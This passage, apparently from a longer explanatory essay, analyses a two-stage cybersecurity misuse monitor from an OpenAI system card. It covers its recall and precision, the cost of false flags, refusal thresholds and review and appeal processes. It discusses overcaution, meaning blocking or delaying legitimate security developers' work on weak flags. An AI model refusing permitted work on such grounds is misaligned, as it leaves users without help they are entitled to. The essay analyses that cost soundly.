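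OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model assesses whether it is harmful or high-risk dual use. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that had defeated an earlier version.

| What the second stage judged | Recall | Precision |
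|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three-fifths of the flags on requests were wrong, as were about three-quarters of the flags on answers. The test examples were unusually hard, so these figures aren't estimates for ordinary traffic. But precision could be lower in ordinary traffic if harmful requests are rarer there than in the test. Some flags counted as correct may also have been on legitimate work, because OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual use covers activities that professional testers carry out.

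The first stage sends nearly everything that people who write security software do to the second stage, so whether they are wrongly blocked depends almost entirely on the second stage.

OpenAI warns that false alarms can also delay the detection of real attackers, because they add to the work of automated systems and human reviewers and create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem.

### Matching the response to the alarm

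The best response to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be correct. Under the invented penalties used earlier to compare responses, helping in full was best when the chance of misuse was below about 0.7%, and refusing was best above about 7.4%. A flag from the opening example's monitor raises that chance only from 0.01% to about 0.1%, so a flagged user should still get full help. After the second check, the chance is nearly 8%, which would be just enough to justify refusing.

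Precision also determines whether people can review the flags. If each case takes five minutes, reviewing the first monitor's 10,008 flags would take 834 hours, or about 90 hours for each misuser. After the second check, the remaining 108 flags would take nine hours. A weak alarm should therefore lead to another automatic check, and a stronger one to human review. Suspension should follow only when a reviewer has found convincing evidence.

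OpenAI uses a mild response of this kind for some GPT-5.6 models. When a request looks risky, the user may have to wait while an automatic check runs, and the answer continues if it passes. OpenAI tells users that the notice about this check doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. But an account with many flagged requests may face extra checks on every request for a time, even those unrelated to security. Someone developing backup software could therefore have to wait for help with a holiday booking page because earlier requests about encryption code were flagged.

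Users should be able to appeal any response that takes something away from them. OpenAI lets API customers contact support if they think it has wrongly limited their access and they can't wait for the seven-day restriction to end. For repeated blocks, it asks for the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. Those details would let a reviewer find the flagged request without reading the user's whole history.

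Appeals can help a company find faults in its monitor, but they aren't a reliable measure of precision, because many wrongly flagged users will give up and some attackers will appeal. Reviewing a random sample of flags would give a better estimate of precision. Recall is harder to measure on real traffic. In the opening example, a reviewer would have to find about one missed misuser among 90,000 unflagged people, so the company would need to plant test attacks instead.

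A successful appeal should also change how the monitor treats the same work in future. Otherwise, the security developer with 80 false flags would have to appeal 80 times.
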